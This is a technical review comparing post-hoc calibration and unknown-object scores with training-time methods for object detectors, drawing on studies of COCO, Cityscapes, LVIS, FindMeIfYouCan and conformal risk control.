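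Scarcity of labelled objects is a more serious problem when there are many classes. The LVIS dataset has more than 1,000 classes, some with only one labelled object in the validation set. Kuzucu and colleagues tested three detectors on LVIS and used isotonic regression to lower their LaECE0 from 25–26% to about 17%, which is still about twice as high as on COCO. If no boxes remained for a class after thresholding, the researchers left its confidences unchanged.

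Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, addressed small fitting sets differently, using a Bayesian version of the correction that also estimates how uncertain the correction is. For a rare class, this estimate could show the user that the corrected confidence depends on very few examples.

A shortage of labelled images that the detector hasn't trained on is also a weak argument for training-time losses. Their users still need such images to choose an operating threshold, because the best threshold differs between detectors. Kuzucu and colleagues used one set of images both to choose thresholds and to fit corrections.

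### Why one temperature is too weak

The second premise is largely correct. A single temperature fitted on matching images lowered LaECE0 only from 12.7% to 12.5% on COCO, and raised it from 20.3% to 20.9% on Cityscapes. The table shows how the error fell as Kuzucu and colleagues made the correction more flexible.

| Correction | LaECE0 on COCO (%) | LaECE0 on Cityscapes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 20.3 |
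| One temperature | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| One temperature per class, low-scoring boxes dropped | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| The same with a shift (Platt scaling) | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The shift made an even larger difference to D-ECE on COCO, reducing it from 10.0% to 2.4%. Temperature scaling alone can't change a confidence of 0.5, but adding the shift makes this possible. The weakness of temperature scaling is therefore a reason to use a better correction, but not in itself a reason to retrain.

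Even scaling by a single temperature compared better with Cal-DETR than the usual test suggested. When Kuzucu and colleagues varied the confidence threshold, temperature scaling had a lower D-ECE at every threshold except the usual 0.30, where Cal-DETR's was lower, even though they had fitted the temperature on Objects365.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) has since compared dozens of corrections for classifiers in nearly 2,000 experiments, each combining a dataset with a trained classifier. It ranked the methods by win rate, the share of competing methods that a method beats in an experiment. With two classes, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling and beta calibration, which all apply a similar logistic formula. The two-class case is the closest to confidence in a single box, since the box is either correct or not.

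The benefit of a correction varied widely. For two-class image classifiers, Platt scaling had a win rate above 0.8, while leaving the classifier uncorrected had a win rate below 0.2. For older methods on tabular data, the best correction had a win rate of only about 0.6, compared with about 0.5 for leaving them uncorrected. Berta and colleagues found that applying Platt scaling directly to the probabilities, as the scikit-learn library does, instead of to the logits made these older methods worse.

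They also found that smooth corrections did better than ones with steps. Ordinary isotonic regression did worse than a variant that connects the steps with straight lines. This seems to conflict with the detector results, where isotonic regression had a lower LaECE0 than Platt scaling for all 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues tested. The measure may be part of the explanation, because LaECE0 uses bins, and Berta and colleagues warn that errors computed from bins favour corrections with steps.

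But isotonic regression also did better on LaACE0, which has no shared bins, for all 14 detectors, by 0.3 to 0.9 points. The amount of data may be another reason, since COCO has far more boxes than many of the classification datasets have examples. Only 41 of the CalArena experiments used images, and none used a detector, so CalArena's ranking is at most a guide to what to try. A developer with few fitting images could reasonably start with Platt scaling and compare it with the smoothed form of isotonic regression.

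### What adjusting all the weights achieved

The third premise is correct in principle, because training can give different confidences to two boxes that now have the same one. Calibration losses may or may not do this in practice.

On Cityscapes, much of the apparent benefit of calibration during training came from comparisons with poorly trained detectors. Earlier papers had trained Deformable DETR for 50 passes through the training images, as is usual for COCO, although the Cityscapes training set is about 40 times smaller. Kuzucu and colleagues trained it for 200 passes on larger images and kept the other settings the same.

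| Training on Cityscapes | D-ECE (%) | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Plain detector, short training | 13.8 | 26.8 |
| Cal-DETR, short training | 8.4 | 28.4 |
| Plain detector, long training | 2.9 | 36.1 |
| Cal-DETR, long training | 4.0 | 34.9 |

Better training reduced the plain detector's D-ECE by about 11 points, twice as much as Cal-DETR had. With long training, Cal-DETR no longer had an advantage. The difference between 2.9% and 4.0% is small and comes from single runs, so we can conclude only that the two were about equal.

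Other losses did worse in this setting. In a separate test on 250 Cityscapes images, the plain detector had a D-ECE of 3.2% and an AP of 37.3, compared with 8.3% and 30.7 with BPC, and 30.9% and 34.2 with TCD. TCD's high D-ECE is partly expected, because its localisation gap pulls confidence towards IoU, and TCD did lower LaECE0 from 20.3% to 16.8%. Kuzucu and colleagues had to write their own version of TCD for this detector, and they didn't tune any of the losses for the longer training. Tuning might have improved the results, but a developer who adds such a loss would have to tune it too.

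Even the well-trained plain detector gave confidences that didn't match expected overlap (LaECE0 of 20.3%), although they matched precision closely. Isotonic regression reduced the error to 9.0% without retraining the detector.

Post-hoc corrections are also easy to apply to other designs. Kuzucu and colleagues corrected 14 detectors on COCO, including one-stage and two-stage detectors, members of the DETR family and two detectors that accept class names as text. Before correction, LaECE0 ranged from 10.6% to 34.4%. After isotonic regression, it ranged from 6.7% to 8.9%. The LRP error, which measures accuracy, changed by at most 0.1 points. Some of the results, in per cent, were:

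| Detector | LaECE0 before | LaECE0 after | LaACE0 before | LaACE0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UP-DETR | 34.4 | 8.2 | 35.2 | 22.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 23.5 |
| ATSS | 19.1 | 8.5 | 34.0 | 24.1 |
| Deformable DETR | 12.7 | 7.7 | 27.1 | 23.1 |
| Co-DETR | 10.8 | 6.7 | 23.0 | 19.3 |

Cal-DETR left UP-DETR badly miscalibrated. The badly calibrated detectors ended up almost as well calibrated as the others, so a simple function of the confidence can remove most of their original calibration error.

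The average gap for each box, LaACE0, fell much less and stayed near 20% or above. Isotonic regression can make the average confidence at each level match the average overlap, but boxes that share a confidence still have different overlaps. After correction, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors in the test, had the lowest LaACE0. A training method that reduced this remaining error would provide an improvement that rescaling can't.

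### Calibration under domain shift

The fourth premise is that calibration learned during training holds when conditions change. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted their corrections on ordinary COCO and Cityscapes images and tested them on corrupted images, Foggy Cityscapes and Obj45K. Each corrupted image had one of 15 distortions, such as noise, blur or snow, at one of three strengths. Foggy Cityscapes simulates visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. Obj45K consists of 45,000 Objects365 photographs with COCO's classes. The table shows LaECE0 in per cent.

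| Method | Corrupted COCO | Obj45K | Corrupted Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 16.4 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| TCD | 14.6 | 16.3 | 23.2 | 24.4 |
| BPC | 14.1 | 17.3 | 28.1 | 24.7 |
| Cal-DETR | 13.8 | 18.8 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 12.8 | 17.0 | 17.7 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 10.7 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 10.0 |

In fog, isotonic regression almost halved the error, even though it had been fitted without any foggy images. All three training-time methods were worse than the plain detector. This reverses the earlier finding that BPC and Cal-DETR improved calibration in fog. That finding used D-ECE and detectors with short training.

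Corrections were less effective under stronger changes. On corrupted Cityscapes, the detector corrected with isotonic regression had a LaECE0 of 16.4%, compared with 9.0% on the original images. Its LaACE0 was 25.8%, slightly worse than the uncorrected detector's 25.6%.

On Obj45K, isotonic regression worsened LaECE0 from 16.4% to 17.2%. The correction had been fitted on COCO, while Obj45K's photographs come from Objects365. The fitting experiment showed the same problem when a correction fitted on Objects365 was applied to COCO. The correction is based on how well boxes at each confidence fit the labelled objects in one collection. In another collection, boxes with the same confidence may fit better or worse, because the photographs differ or because the annotators followed different rules.

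Training-time losses helped little here either. TCD matched the plain detector on Obj45K, and BPC and Cal-DETR were worse. Isotonic regression still had the lowest LaACE0 on these photographs, at 33.3% compared with 35.3% for Cal-DETR and 35.8% for the plain detector. Anyone who moves a detector to a new camera or region should therefore measure calibration there and refit the correction, however the detector was trained.

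### What rescaling cannot recover

Berta and colleagues explain the limit of post-hoc calibration by splitting a prediction's error into calibration error and refinement error. Refinement error comes from the model's inability to tell cases apart. A function applied to the confidences can remove calibration error but cannot lower refinement error. The function leaves refinement error unchanged if it keeps different confidences different, and may raise it if it makes some of them equal.

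The ten-box example shows the difference. Four of five boxes at 0.8 are correct, as are two of five at 0.4. The average squared difference between confidence and correctness, called the Brier score, is 0.20. D-ECE is 0, so all of this is refinement error. The table compares the original confidences, in the first row, with two changed versions:

| Confidences of the two groups | D-ECE | Brier score |
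|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.64 and 0.16 (squared) | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 (merged) | 0 | 0.24 |

Taking the square root of 0.64 and 0.16 restores the first row, but nothing can restore it from the merged confidences. No function of the confidence can bring the Brier score below 0.20, because it would have to treat the wrong box at 0.8 differently from the four correct boxes with the same confidence. Berta and colleagues therefore judge a correction by how much it lowers the Brier score. This comparison penalizes a method for losing discrimination, which D-ECE does not measure.

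A post-hoc method can get past this limit if it uses more than the confidence. Küppers let the correction also depend on the position of the box. For example, a detector might be more overconfident near the edge of the image, where objects are cut off, than in the centre. The correction can then lower a confidence of 0.8 at the edge and leave the same confidence unchanged in the centre. He also reports that calibration significantly improved object tracking, which links the detections of an object across video frames.

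*Optimizing Calibration by Gaining Aware of Prediction Correctness* (2024) describes a method that chooses a separate temperature for each image a classifier receives. It runs the classifier on the original image and on altered copies, such as greyscale and rotated versions. If the predictions disagree, the original prediction is more likely to be wrong. A small network receives the class probabilities for the copies and outputs the temperature. In one illustration, the classifier mislabelled a cat with a confidence of 0.46. A correction trained with the ordinary log loss raised this to 0.54, and the new method lowered it to 0.29. The classifier's weights stay the same, but with three altered copies it runs four times for each image.

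### When training still matters

Zhang and Su accept the finding that isotonic regression beats Cal-DETR. They conclude that calibration during training is useful only if it targets a property that later rescaling can't recover. Their example is the calibration loss with IoU as its target, which trains a detector to assign low confidence to well-centred boxes around tiny people.

Rescaling could undo this if the loss lowered all confidences by a similar amount. But if the loss lowered the confidence of boxes around tiny people to 0.4, and the detector also gives 0.4 to many false boxes around warm stones, rescaling would raise both. Training with a better target could give the two groups different confidences.

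Their measurements only partly support this. They applied temperature scaling to the detector trained with the IoU target and measured the average gap between confidence and NWD, the similarity measure they recommend for tiny objects. The gap was 6.8% in images with low contrast, 5.8% with medium contrast and 5.6% with high contrast. The detector trained with NWD as its target had larger gaps, of about 9%, even though its loss was designed to reduce them.

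Zhang and Su reply that temperature scaling only shifted all the confidences together. On correct boxes alone, it left the squared difference between confidence and IoU at 0.029, while training with NWD lowered it to 0.027. This supports their argument, but the gain is small.

Another of their experiments gives a better example of an error that rescaling can't undo. They cut people out of low-contrast infrared images and pasted them into images where people usually stand out clearly. This raised the detector's confidence by 0.15 on average compared with pasting them into another low-contrast image. Moving people in the other direction lowered it by 0.11. The samples were small, with 44 and 36 pasted people. The person's pixels were the same, so the confidence depended partly on the background. A function whose only input is the final confidence can't determine how much of it came from the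 background.

Zhang and Su then weakened this dependence during training. They divided each training image into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and slightly changed the brightness and contrast of each block independently, which made the relation between a person and the surroundings less reliable. They added no calibration loss term, but the gap between confidence and IoU fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, to 5.2%, 5.0% and 4.9% in the three contrast groups. Isotonic regression, applied to the detector trained with the IoU target, had left gaps above 6%. AP fell from 93.5 to 92.7. Zhang and Su used this change to diagnose the problem rather than as a recommended method, but it shows that training can reduce an error that remains after rescaling.

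A developer can combine the two approaches, but there is little evidence that this helps. Kuzucu and colleagues applied their corrections only to detectors trained without a calibration loss. Zhang and Su added isotonic regression to their NWD-trained detector, which lowered the squared error of its confidences from 0.0200 to 0.0179. They also compared this combination with isotonic regression on the IoU-trained detector, and neither had consistently lower squared error across training runs. Their comparison of corrections doesn't include isotonic regression on a detector trained without any calibration loss, and a developer would need that result to decide whether the loss is worth adding.

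A developer could test this by training the detector with and without the calibration loss, fitting the same correction to both on the same held-out images, and comparing their Brier scores and AP on new images. If the scores are equal, the loss has only done what the correction would have done. If the detector trained with the loss still has a lower Brier score, the loss has probably helped it distinguish correct boxes from wrong ones.

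## How trained methods for unknown objects compare with post-hoc scores

Training a detector to separate unknown objects takes extra computing time and must be repeated whenever the detector changes, so it is worthwhile only if it beats the best post-hoc score on the original detector. Earlier comparisons mostly relied on the test sets that Du and colleagues assembled for VOS, which trains on synthetic outliers, and two later studies found faults in those sets.

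### Known objects in the "unknown" test images

The "unknown" images in these test sets come from COCO and OpenImages and should contain no known class, so every box a detector outputs on them counts as an error. He, Wu and colleagues (2025) challenged this assumption for YOLO detectors in *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*. Wu, He and colleagues (2025) extended that work in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*. They ran a detector with more than 500 classes on the 1,852 OpenImages photographs, and it found known objects in 104 of them (5.6%). Those objects accounted for 12.8% of the boxes from a detector trained on PASCAL VOC and 13.8% of the boxes from one trained on BDD100K.

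In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) inspected the images by hand. They found that 106 images contained people or parts of people and 142 contained dining tables, which are a PASCAL VOC class. In several of the table images, the labels covered only the food and cutlery.

A correct "car" box on such an image counts as a failure to reject an unknown object. Suppose a fraction c of the boxes in the "unknown" set surround known objects, and their scores are distributed like those of other known objects. Then

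measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 0.5

measured FPR95 = (1 − c) × true FPR95 + c × 0.95

With c = 0.13, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.85, and a true FPR95 of 40% is measured as 47%. Even a perfect score would have a measured AUROC of only 0.94 and an FPR95 of 12%. A detector that finds more of the leftover cars has a larger c, so it looks worse at rejecting unknown objects.

When Wu and colleagues removed the 104 images, FPR95 fell by 9.9 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.6 for BDD100K. The formula gives a drop of 9.9 points only if the true FPR95 is about 18%, far below the values they report for any score on these data. Removing whole images probably also removed some unknown objects that were hard to reject.

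The known test images have the opposite fault, because some contain unlabelled unknown objects such as camels and penguins. A pretrained detector found 746 unknown objects alongside 12,648 known ones in the PASCAL VOC test images, and 8,129 alongside 185,945 in BDD100K. FPR95 uses a threshold that keeps 95% of the boxes on these images. Correctly rejecting a camel that the detector called "horse" still counts towards the 5% of boxes that can be rejected, so the threshold has to be more lenient, which lets more unknown objects through in the other test set.

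Wu and colleagues also tried removing atypical known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, before setting the threshold. This lowered the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour distance from 53.8% to 44.7%, but that of the energy score only from 93.1% to 93.0%. The removal is hard to justify, because the detector should report unusual birds too. Wu and colleagues also identified the atypical objects by their distance in feature space, which favours scores based on distance.

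### Counting the objects that a detector ignores

Even with clean test sets, AUROC and FPR95 cover only the boxes a detector outputs. Montoya and colleagues found that a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K output no boxes for 59% of the OpenImages photographs. These images had no effect on either measure, even though a detector that misses an animal on the road can be as dangerous as one that mislabels it.

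The FindMeIfYouCan benchmark has 7,767 images in three groups. The near and far groups are for detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. Near images contain objects such as foxes, bears, zebras and laptops, which resemble a known class, and far images contain only less similar objects. The farther group is for detectors trained on BDD100K, whose street scenes have little in common with the test photographs. Results on the farther group therefore reflect different training data as well as lower similarity.

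The benchmark adds measures from research on open-set detection, in which a detector has to find unknown objects and label them "unknown". Suppose the images contain 100 labelled foxes. The detector draws a box with an IoU of at least 0.5 around 40 of them. A post-hoc score then marks 25 of these boxes "unknown" and leaves 15 as "dog". The results are:

- Unknown recall is 25%, the share of unknown objects that the system finds and marks as unknown.
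- The normalised open-set error is 15%, the share that it reports as a known class.
- The remaining 60% are ignored, and no score can recover them from the detector's boxes.

Unknown precision is the share of boxes marked "unknown" that surround a labelled unknown object. It falls when the system correctly marks an object that nobody labelled, so Montoya and colleagues recommend using the new measures together with AUROC and FPR95.

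On average, the tested systems correctly marked about 14% of near objects as unknown. For far objects, the figure was about 9% for feature-based scores and 3% for most others. Near objects were easier to find but also easier to mistake for known ones. A detector may draw a box around a zebra because it looks like a horse. AUROC and FPR95 showed no consistent difference between near and far objects because they exclude objects the detector missed.

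### VOS against scores on an ordinary detector

Montoya and colleagues tested post-hoc scores on an ordinary Faster R-CNN and on one trained with VOS. The table shows AUROC in per cent, first for unknown objects from COCO and then for those from OpenImages. GEN uses the class probabilities, and LaRD uses activations from an intermediate layer.

| Detector and score | Near | Far | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|
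| Ordinary, energy | 86.5 / 81.5 | 82.3 / 81.8 | 72.4 / 73.3 |
| Ordinary, GEN | 87.4 / 82.8 | 84.5 / 83.7 | 78.8 / 79.6 |
| Ordinary, LaRD | 73.8 / 70.0 | 68.6 / 70.0 | 96.6 / 97.7 |
| VOS, energy | 90.0 / 84.4 | 89.1 / 86.0 | 84.8 / 88.1 |
| VOS, GEN | 89.7 / 85.3 | 89.3 / 86.0 | 86.6 / 89.5 |
| VOS, LaRD | 75.1 / 67.8 | 68.1 / 67.8 | 96.6 / 97.4 |

VOS with its own energy score beat the energy score on the ordinary detector in every column. It led GEN on the ordinary detector by only 1.6 to 4.6 points on near and far objects. On farther objects, LaRD on the ordinary detector beat VOS by about 10 to 12 points, and training with VOS did not improve LaRD. The LaRD results are somewhat inflated because each is the best of three variants. The Mahalanobis distance has no such advantage, but it still reached 89.5% and 89.0% on the ordinary detector, compared with 84.8% and 88.1% for VOS.

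The open-set measures are less favourable to VOS on near objects. With the energy score on the near COCO images, VOS marked 24.6% of unknown objects as unknown, compared with 24.8% for the ordinary detector. It reported 20.5% as known classes, compared with 16.0%, although its AUROC was 3.5 points higher. This is probably because VOS draws boxes around more unknown objects, so more of these boxes score above the threshold even though its score ranks them better. On farther COCO objects, VOS raised unknown recall from 3.0% to 4.7% and lowered the open-set error from 2.0% to 1.8%, but it still ignored about 93% of the objects.

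Based on these results, a developer who can access the features of an ordinary Faster R-CNN has little reason to retrain it with VOS. The gain on near and far objects is modest, and on farther objects a different score achieves a larger gain without retraining. The comparison doesn't extend to other detector designs, since Montoya and colleagues tested VOS only on Faster R-CNN.

### The same score on different detectors

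The choice of score can matter more than the training method, but the best score depends on the detector. Montoya and colleagues also tested post-hoc scores on YOLOv8 (a one-stage detector) and RT-DETR (a fast member of the DETR family). On the near COCO images, the energy score had an AUROC of 86.5% with Faster R-CNN and 68.1% with RT-DETR, while the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 59.8% with Faster R-CNN and 96.6% with RT-DETR.

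For RT-DETR, the choice between these two scores almost entirely determined whether the system marked the unknown objects it found as "unknown" or reported them as known classes. With energy, it marked none of them "unknown" and reported 23.8% of all unknown objects as known classes. With the Mahalanobis distance on the same detector's boxes, it marked 22.8% of all unknown objects "unknown" and reported only 0.9% as known classes.

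Energy also performed poorly on YOLOv8, with an AUROC of 57.0% on the near COCO images, compared with 85.2% for softmax confidence. Wu and colleagues found energy among the weakest scores for YOLOv10 too. Comparing a retrained detector with energy alone could therefore make retraining look far more useful than it is.

### Fine-tuning on close relatives of the known classes

Instead of only filtering a detector's boxes, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector so that it would draw fewer boxes on unknown objects. They asked a language model for classes that resemble the known ones and collected about 2,000 photographs of such classes from Caltech 256, an older image collection. They then fine-tuned YOLOv10 for 20 passes on these photographs and the original training images. The classification loss was

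L = L(known images) + λ × L(outlier images)

where every candidate box on an outlier image counts as background, and λ sets the weight of the outliers.

Du and colleagues found that background candidates make poor outliers for VOS, partly because some contain pieces of known objects. The Caltech photographs don't have this problem because Wu and colleagues screened them for known classes.

The test set has 1,000 near and 1,000 far images from OpenImages, excluding those in which another detector found a known class. The table shows how many boxes each detector output on these 2,000 images. The ideal is zero, because the images should contain no known objects. The filter uses nearest-neighbour distance, with a threshold meant to keep 95% of known objects.

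| Detector, known classes | Original | Filter only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10, PASCAL VOC | 1,386 | 617 | 457 | 194 |
| YOLOv10, BDD100K | 1,367 | 734 | 218 | 127 |
| Faster R-CNN, PASCAL VOC | 3,485 | 1,833 | 1,797 | 963 |
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100K | 4,210 | 2,115 | 636 | 374 |
| RT-DETR, PASCAL VOC | 3,900 | 2,644 | 1,930 | 856 |
| RT-DETR, BDD100K | 4,365 | 2,660 | 1,393 | 765 |

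Fine-tuning removed more false boxes than the filter in every row, though the two were almost equal for Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC. The YOLOv10 detector lost about one point of AP on BDD100K.

The filter remained useful after fine-tuning. For YOLOv10 on BDD100K, it let through 54% of the false boxes from the original detector and 58% of those from the fine-tuned one, so fine-tuning did not simply remove the boxes that the filter would have caught anyway. For RT-DETR on PASCAL VOC, the filter became more effective, letting through 68% of the false boxes before fine-tuning and 44% afterwards.

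The combined results for YOLOv10 are somewhat optimistic because their filter thresholds exclude atypical known objects. With thresholds for all known objects, the FPR95 values that Wu and colleagues report imply 264 boxes instead of 194 for PASCAL VOC, a total reduction of 81% instead of 86%. For BDD100K, they imply 150 boxes instead of 127, a total reduction of 89% instead of 91%.

### What fine-tuning changes

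Fine-tuning may have lowered the detector's confidence in all its boxes, including those on known objects. On the near images, the average confidence of YOLOv10's boxes fell from 0.46 to 0.29, close to the fixed operating threshold of 0.25. AP might not show a similar drop on known objects, because it depends only on how the boxes rank by confidence. Wu and colleagues report that recall hardly changed for small and heavily occluded known objects, which is some evidence against a general drop. A stricter test would raise the original detector's threshold until both detectors found the same number of known objects, and then compare their false boxes.

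Fine-tuning on outlier classes similar to the known classes removed the most false boxes, but dissimilar classes also removed most of them. In a separate test on BDD100K, the original YOLOv10 detector output 1,344 false boxes. Fine-tuning reduced this to 203 with the outlier classes whose names were closest in meaning to the known classes, and to 334 with the most distant candidates. AP fell from 26.3 to 24.6 with the closest classes and to 25.2 with the most distant.

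For Faster R-CNN, Wu and colleagues froze the backbone and retrained only the proposal network and the second stage. This cut the false boxes on near images from 2,576 to 394 for BDD100K, so the frozen features must have contained much of the information needed to reject these objects. For PASCAL VOC, the number fell only from 2,150 to 1,201. The known classes in PASCAL VOC include several animals, so the features may separate them less well from similar unknown animals.

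If a team already knows which unknown object causes trouble, it needs very few images to fine-tune the detector. The BDD100K detector often labelled horses "pedestrian". Fine-tuning it on 100 horse photographs reduced such boxes on about 900 other photographs from over 1,000 to roughly 300. In a test with different numbers of training photographs, 64 were enough to remove more than 60% of the false boxes, and using more than 200 brought little further improvement.

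However, the fine-tuned detector learns to treat the horse as background, so it no longer reports a false pedestrian or any other object there. A car that would have braked for the false pedestrian may now keep driving. On the open-set measures of Montoya and colleagues, fine-tuning should lower the share of unknown objects reported as known and raise the share ignored. This suits software that counts pedestrians, but not software that must avoid obstacles, unless another sensor detects them. A post-hoc filter can instead mark the original detector's box "unknown" and keep its position.

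### How the training recipe changes a post-hoc score

Training can also affect separation unintentionally. Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc scores on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, and no score was best for all the classifiers. The kind of unknown image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The pairing of training recipe and score explained another 21%, far more than either the recipe or the score did alone. When they left out the near-unknown images, which all the scores separated poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

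Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, lowered accuracy and AUROC when the alterations were strong. Some heavily regularised recipes increased the overlap between known and unknown images and narrowed the range of the highest logits. These included MixUp and CutMix, which combine pairs of training images, and a newer recipe from the TorchVision software library.

ASH, SCALE and ReAct modify a network's activations before computing energy, and few training recipes improved their results over the original recipe. ReAct, for example, clips unusually high activations, so it loses its advantage if a new recipe changes which activations are high. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that researchers had tuned such scores to ordinary training. SCALE still had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between classifiers.

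GRAM, which compares feature statistics from several layers, ranked second and was more consistent. Its average AUROC across the recipes was only 1.7 points below its result for the original recipe. For networks trained with heavy regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores of this kind or distance-based scores such as nearest-neighbour distance.

Part of the difference between scores comes from known images that the classifier gets wrong. Softmax confidence separated unknown images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known images with an AUROC of only 67.7%. GRAM reached 89.7% in both cases, but it was no better than chance at telling correct classifications from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 50.0% compared with 84.8% for softmax confidence. A system that has to detect both unknown objects and classification errors may therefore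 need two scores, a calibrated confidence for known classes and a separate score for unknown objects.

### Label smoothing and the cost of better calibration

Label smoothing limits confidence, which can improve calibration but weaken separation. If a classifier has two classes, "dog" and "cat", and a training target of 0.95 for dogs, the smoothed loss for any dog is lowest when the "dog" logit is 2.9 above the "cat" logit. Without smoothing, the difference might be 8 for a typical dog, 5 for an unusual dog and 4 for a fox.

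All three confidences are then above 0.98. If only 95% of the predictions on new dog images are right, the classifier is overconfident, but a threshold of 4.5 on the logit difference still separates both dogs from the fox. Smoothing pulls the logit difference for both dogs towards 2.9, which gives them a calibrated confidence of 0.95. Smoothing sets no target for foxes, but a fox that activates the same features as a dog will probably end up near 2.9 too. The classifier is then better calibrated, but its confidence no longer distinguishes the fox from the dogs.

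Whether separation is lost depends on how much the logits of unknown objects shrink compared with those of known ones. The same is true of the penalty on logit length that Wei and colleagues tried before settling on LogitNorm.

Krumpl and colleagues observed harm from MixUp and CutMix, which fits this explanation because both methods blend labels. But both also change the images, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of softer labels.

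In the same study, moderate adversarial training improved calibration but worsened separation. A classifier trained without adversarial alterations had a calibration error of 3.5%, an AUROC of 88.9% and an accuracy of 75.9%. With moderate alterations, calibration error fell below 2%, but AUROC fell to 87.5% and accuracy to 73.2%. The drop in AUROC is small and based on one classifier at each setting. With much stronger alterations, both calibration and separation became worse.

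### From classifiers to detectors

The finding most likely to carry over from classifiers to detectors is that a score has to suit how the network was trained. The two versions of Faster R-CNN show this directly because they share an architecture, but only one was trained with VOS. On the near COCO images, Montoya and colleagues found that VOS raised the AUROC of ASH from 82.9% to 90.2% but lowered that of softmax confidence from 73.8% to 69.1%. Whether VOS appears to help or harm therefore depends on which of these scores a developer tests.

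The differences between Faster R-CNN and RT-DETR are weaker evidence about training, since those detectors also differ in architecture. Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, and a preliminary test on vision transformers supported their main findings, but they did not test detectors, so their ranking of scores may not hold for boxes. A classifier scores every image, whereas a detector scores only the objects it puts boxes around. A training recipe could improve the ranking of those boxes while making the detector miss more unknown objects, and AUROC would reflect only the better ranking.

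Label smoothing may also act differently in detectors that use a separate sigmoid for each class. Raising the target for absent classes from 0 to 0.05, for example, would affect the many empty candidates as well as the known objects. Munir and colleagues tested Cal-DETR's logit mixing, which is related to label smoothing, for calibration on known classes. A team that adopts logit mixing should therefore measure unknown recall and AUROC before and after the change.

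## What can be done when the detector cannot be retrained

Many people use a detector that they did not train and cannot retrain. Their options for handling miscalibrated scores and unknown objects depend on whether they have access to its internal features or only its boxes and scores, and on whether they can run a second model alongside it.

### Obstacles to retraining

Some companies offer detection only as an online service. For example, a customer who sends a photograph to Google's Cloud Vision receives a name, a score and a box for each object, but cannot train the model's weights or inspect its features.

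Other developers publish the weights but not the training images. Google did this with OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts class names as text instead of using a fixed list. A user can fine-tune OWLv2 on other images, but it may then lose some of its generality. When Google's researchers fine-tuned it on LVIS, accuracy rose on that dataset and fell on a collection of others.

*SAM3-O2D2* (Görnhardt, Bartels and Fingscheidt, 2026) criticizes trained methods for unknown objects because they need all the known training images and a new training run for every detector. A single run can take little compute, since SIREN and VOS each trained in a few hours. Compute matters more to a team that maintains many detectors or a much larger model.

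In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI may also have to submit the device for review again after changing the model, for example by retraining it. Under guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new submission.

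Changes that leave the detector's weights alone still need validation. For example, a filter that hides some boxes from a radiologist changes what the device does. But the maker can test the filter separately, because the detector still produces the same boxes.

### Changing only part of the detector

When people say a detector can't be retrained, they often mean only that they can't do a full training run. Popordanoska and colleagues improved calibration with only three passes through COCO's training images, and Wu and colleagues removed most of the false boxes on horses with only 64 photographs.

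Someone who has the weights but not the original images could try such a change with a small labelled collection of their own. This carries the risk seen with OWLv2, so the test images should include every class the detector still has to find, not just those in the new collection. Partial changes do not help customers of an online service, and they still trigger a review where any change of weights requires one.

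### With boxes and scores only

If a service returns confidences, Platt scaling or isotonic regression can correct them using labelled images. Conformal methods instead use labelled images to make the detector's output more cautious, for example by enlarging its boxes, until the average error is below a limit the user chose.

Conformal risk control (CRC) does this for one setting λ, where a larger λ means more caution. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on labelled image i, between 0 and 1. For a limit α and n images, CRC picks the smallest λ for which

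(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the next image. With 99 labelled images and a limit of 5%, their losses may add up to at most 4. With nine labelled images, the left side can't fall below 1/10, so no limit under 10% can be met.

A detector needs more than one setting. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended CRC to three, and called the result SeqCRC:

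1. SeqCRC lowers the confidence threshold until few images have fewer boxes than labelled objects.
2. It enlarges the remaining boxes, for example by a fixed share of their width and height, until they cover nearly all of the area of the labelled objects.
3. It replaces each class label with a set of classes, such as all those above a certain probability, until the sets nearly always include the true class.

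The last two steps depend on the threshold from step 1, which was set using the same images. To account for this, SeqCRC calibrates them with a slightly stricter threshold than the one it uses on new images. Step 1 also keeps enough boxes for the later limits to be achievable. On a new image, the expected losses for box coverage and for the class sets are each guaranteed to be at most their own limit α. The sum of the two limits bounds the expected value of the larger loss on the image.

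Andéol and colleagues tested this on COCO, using 2,500 validation images for calibration and 2,500 others for testing. With a limit of 5% for each loss, the combined loss for DETR was between 8.3% and 10.0% in their best configurations, within the guaranteed limit of 10%.

The rule for pairing true objects with boxes affected how useful the output was. The table shows DETR's results at this limit, with the other settings at their best for each rule. Enlargement is the average factor by which the sides of a box grow.

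| Pairing rule | Boxes per image | Enlargement | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| By class probability | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.04 |
| By a mixture of both | 26.4 | 1.40 | 8.7 |
| By generalised IoU, a common measure of overlap | 26.4 | 29.1 | 46.8 |

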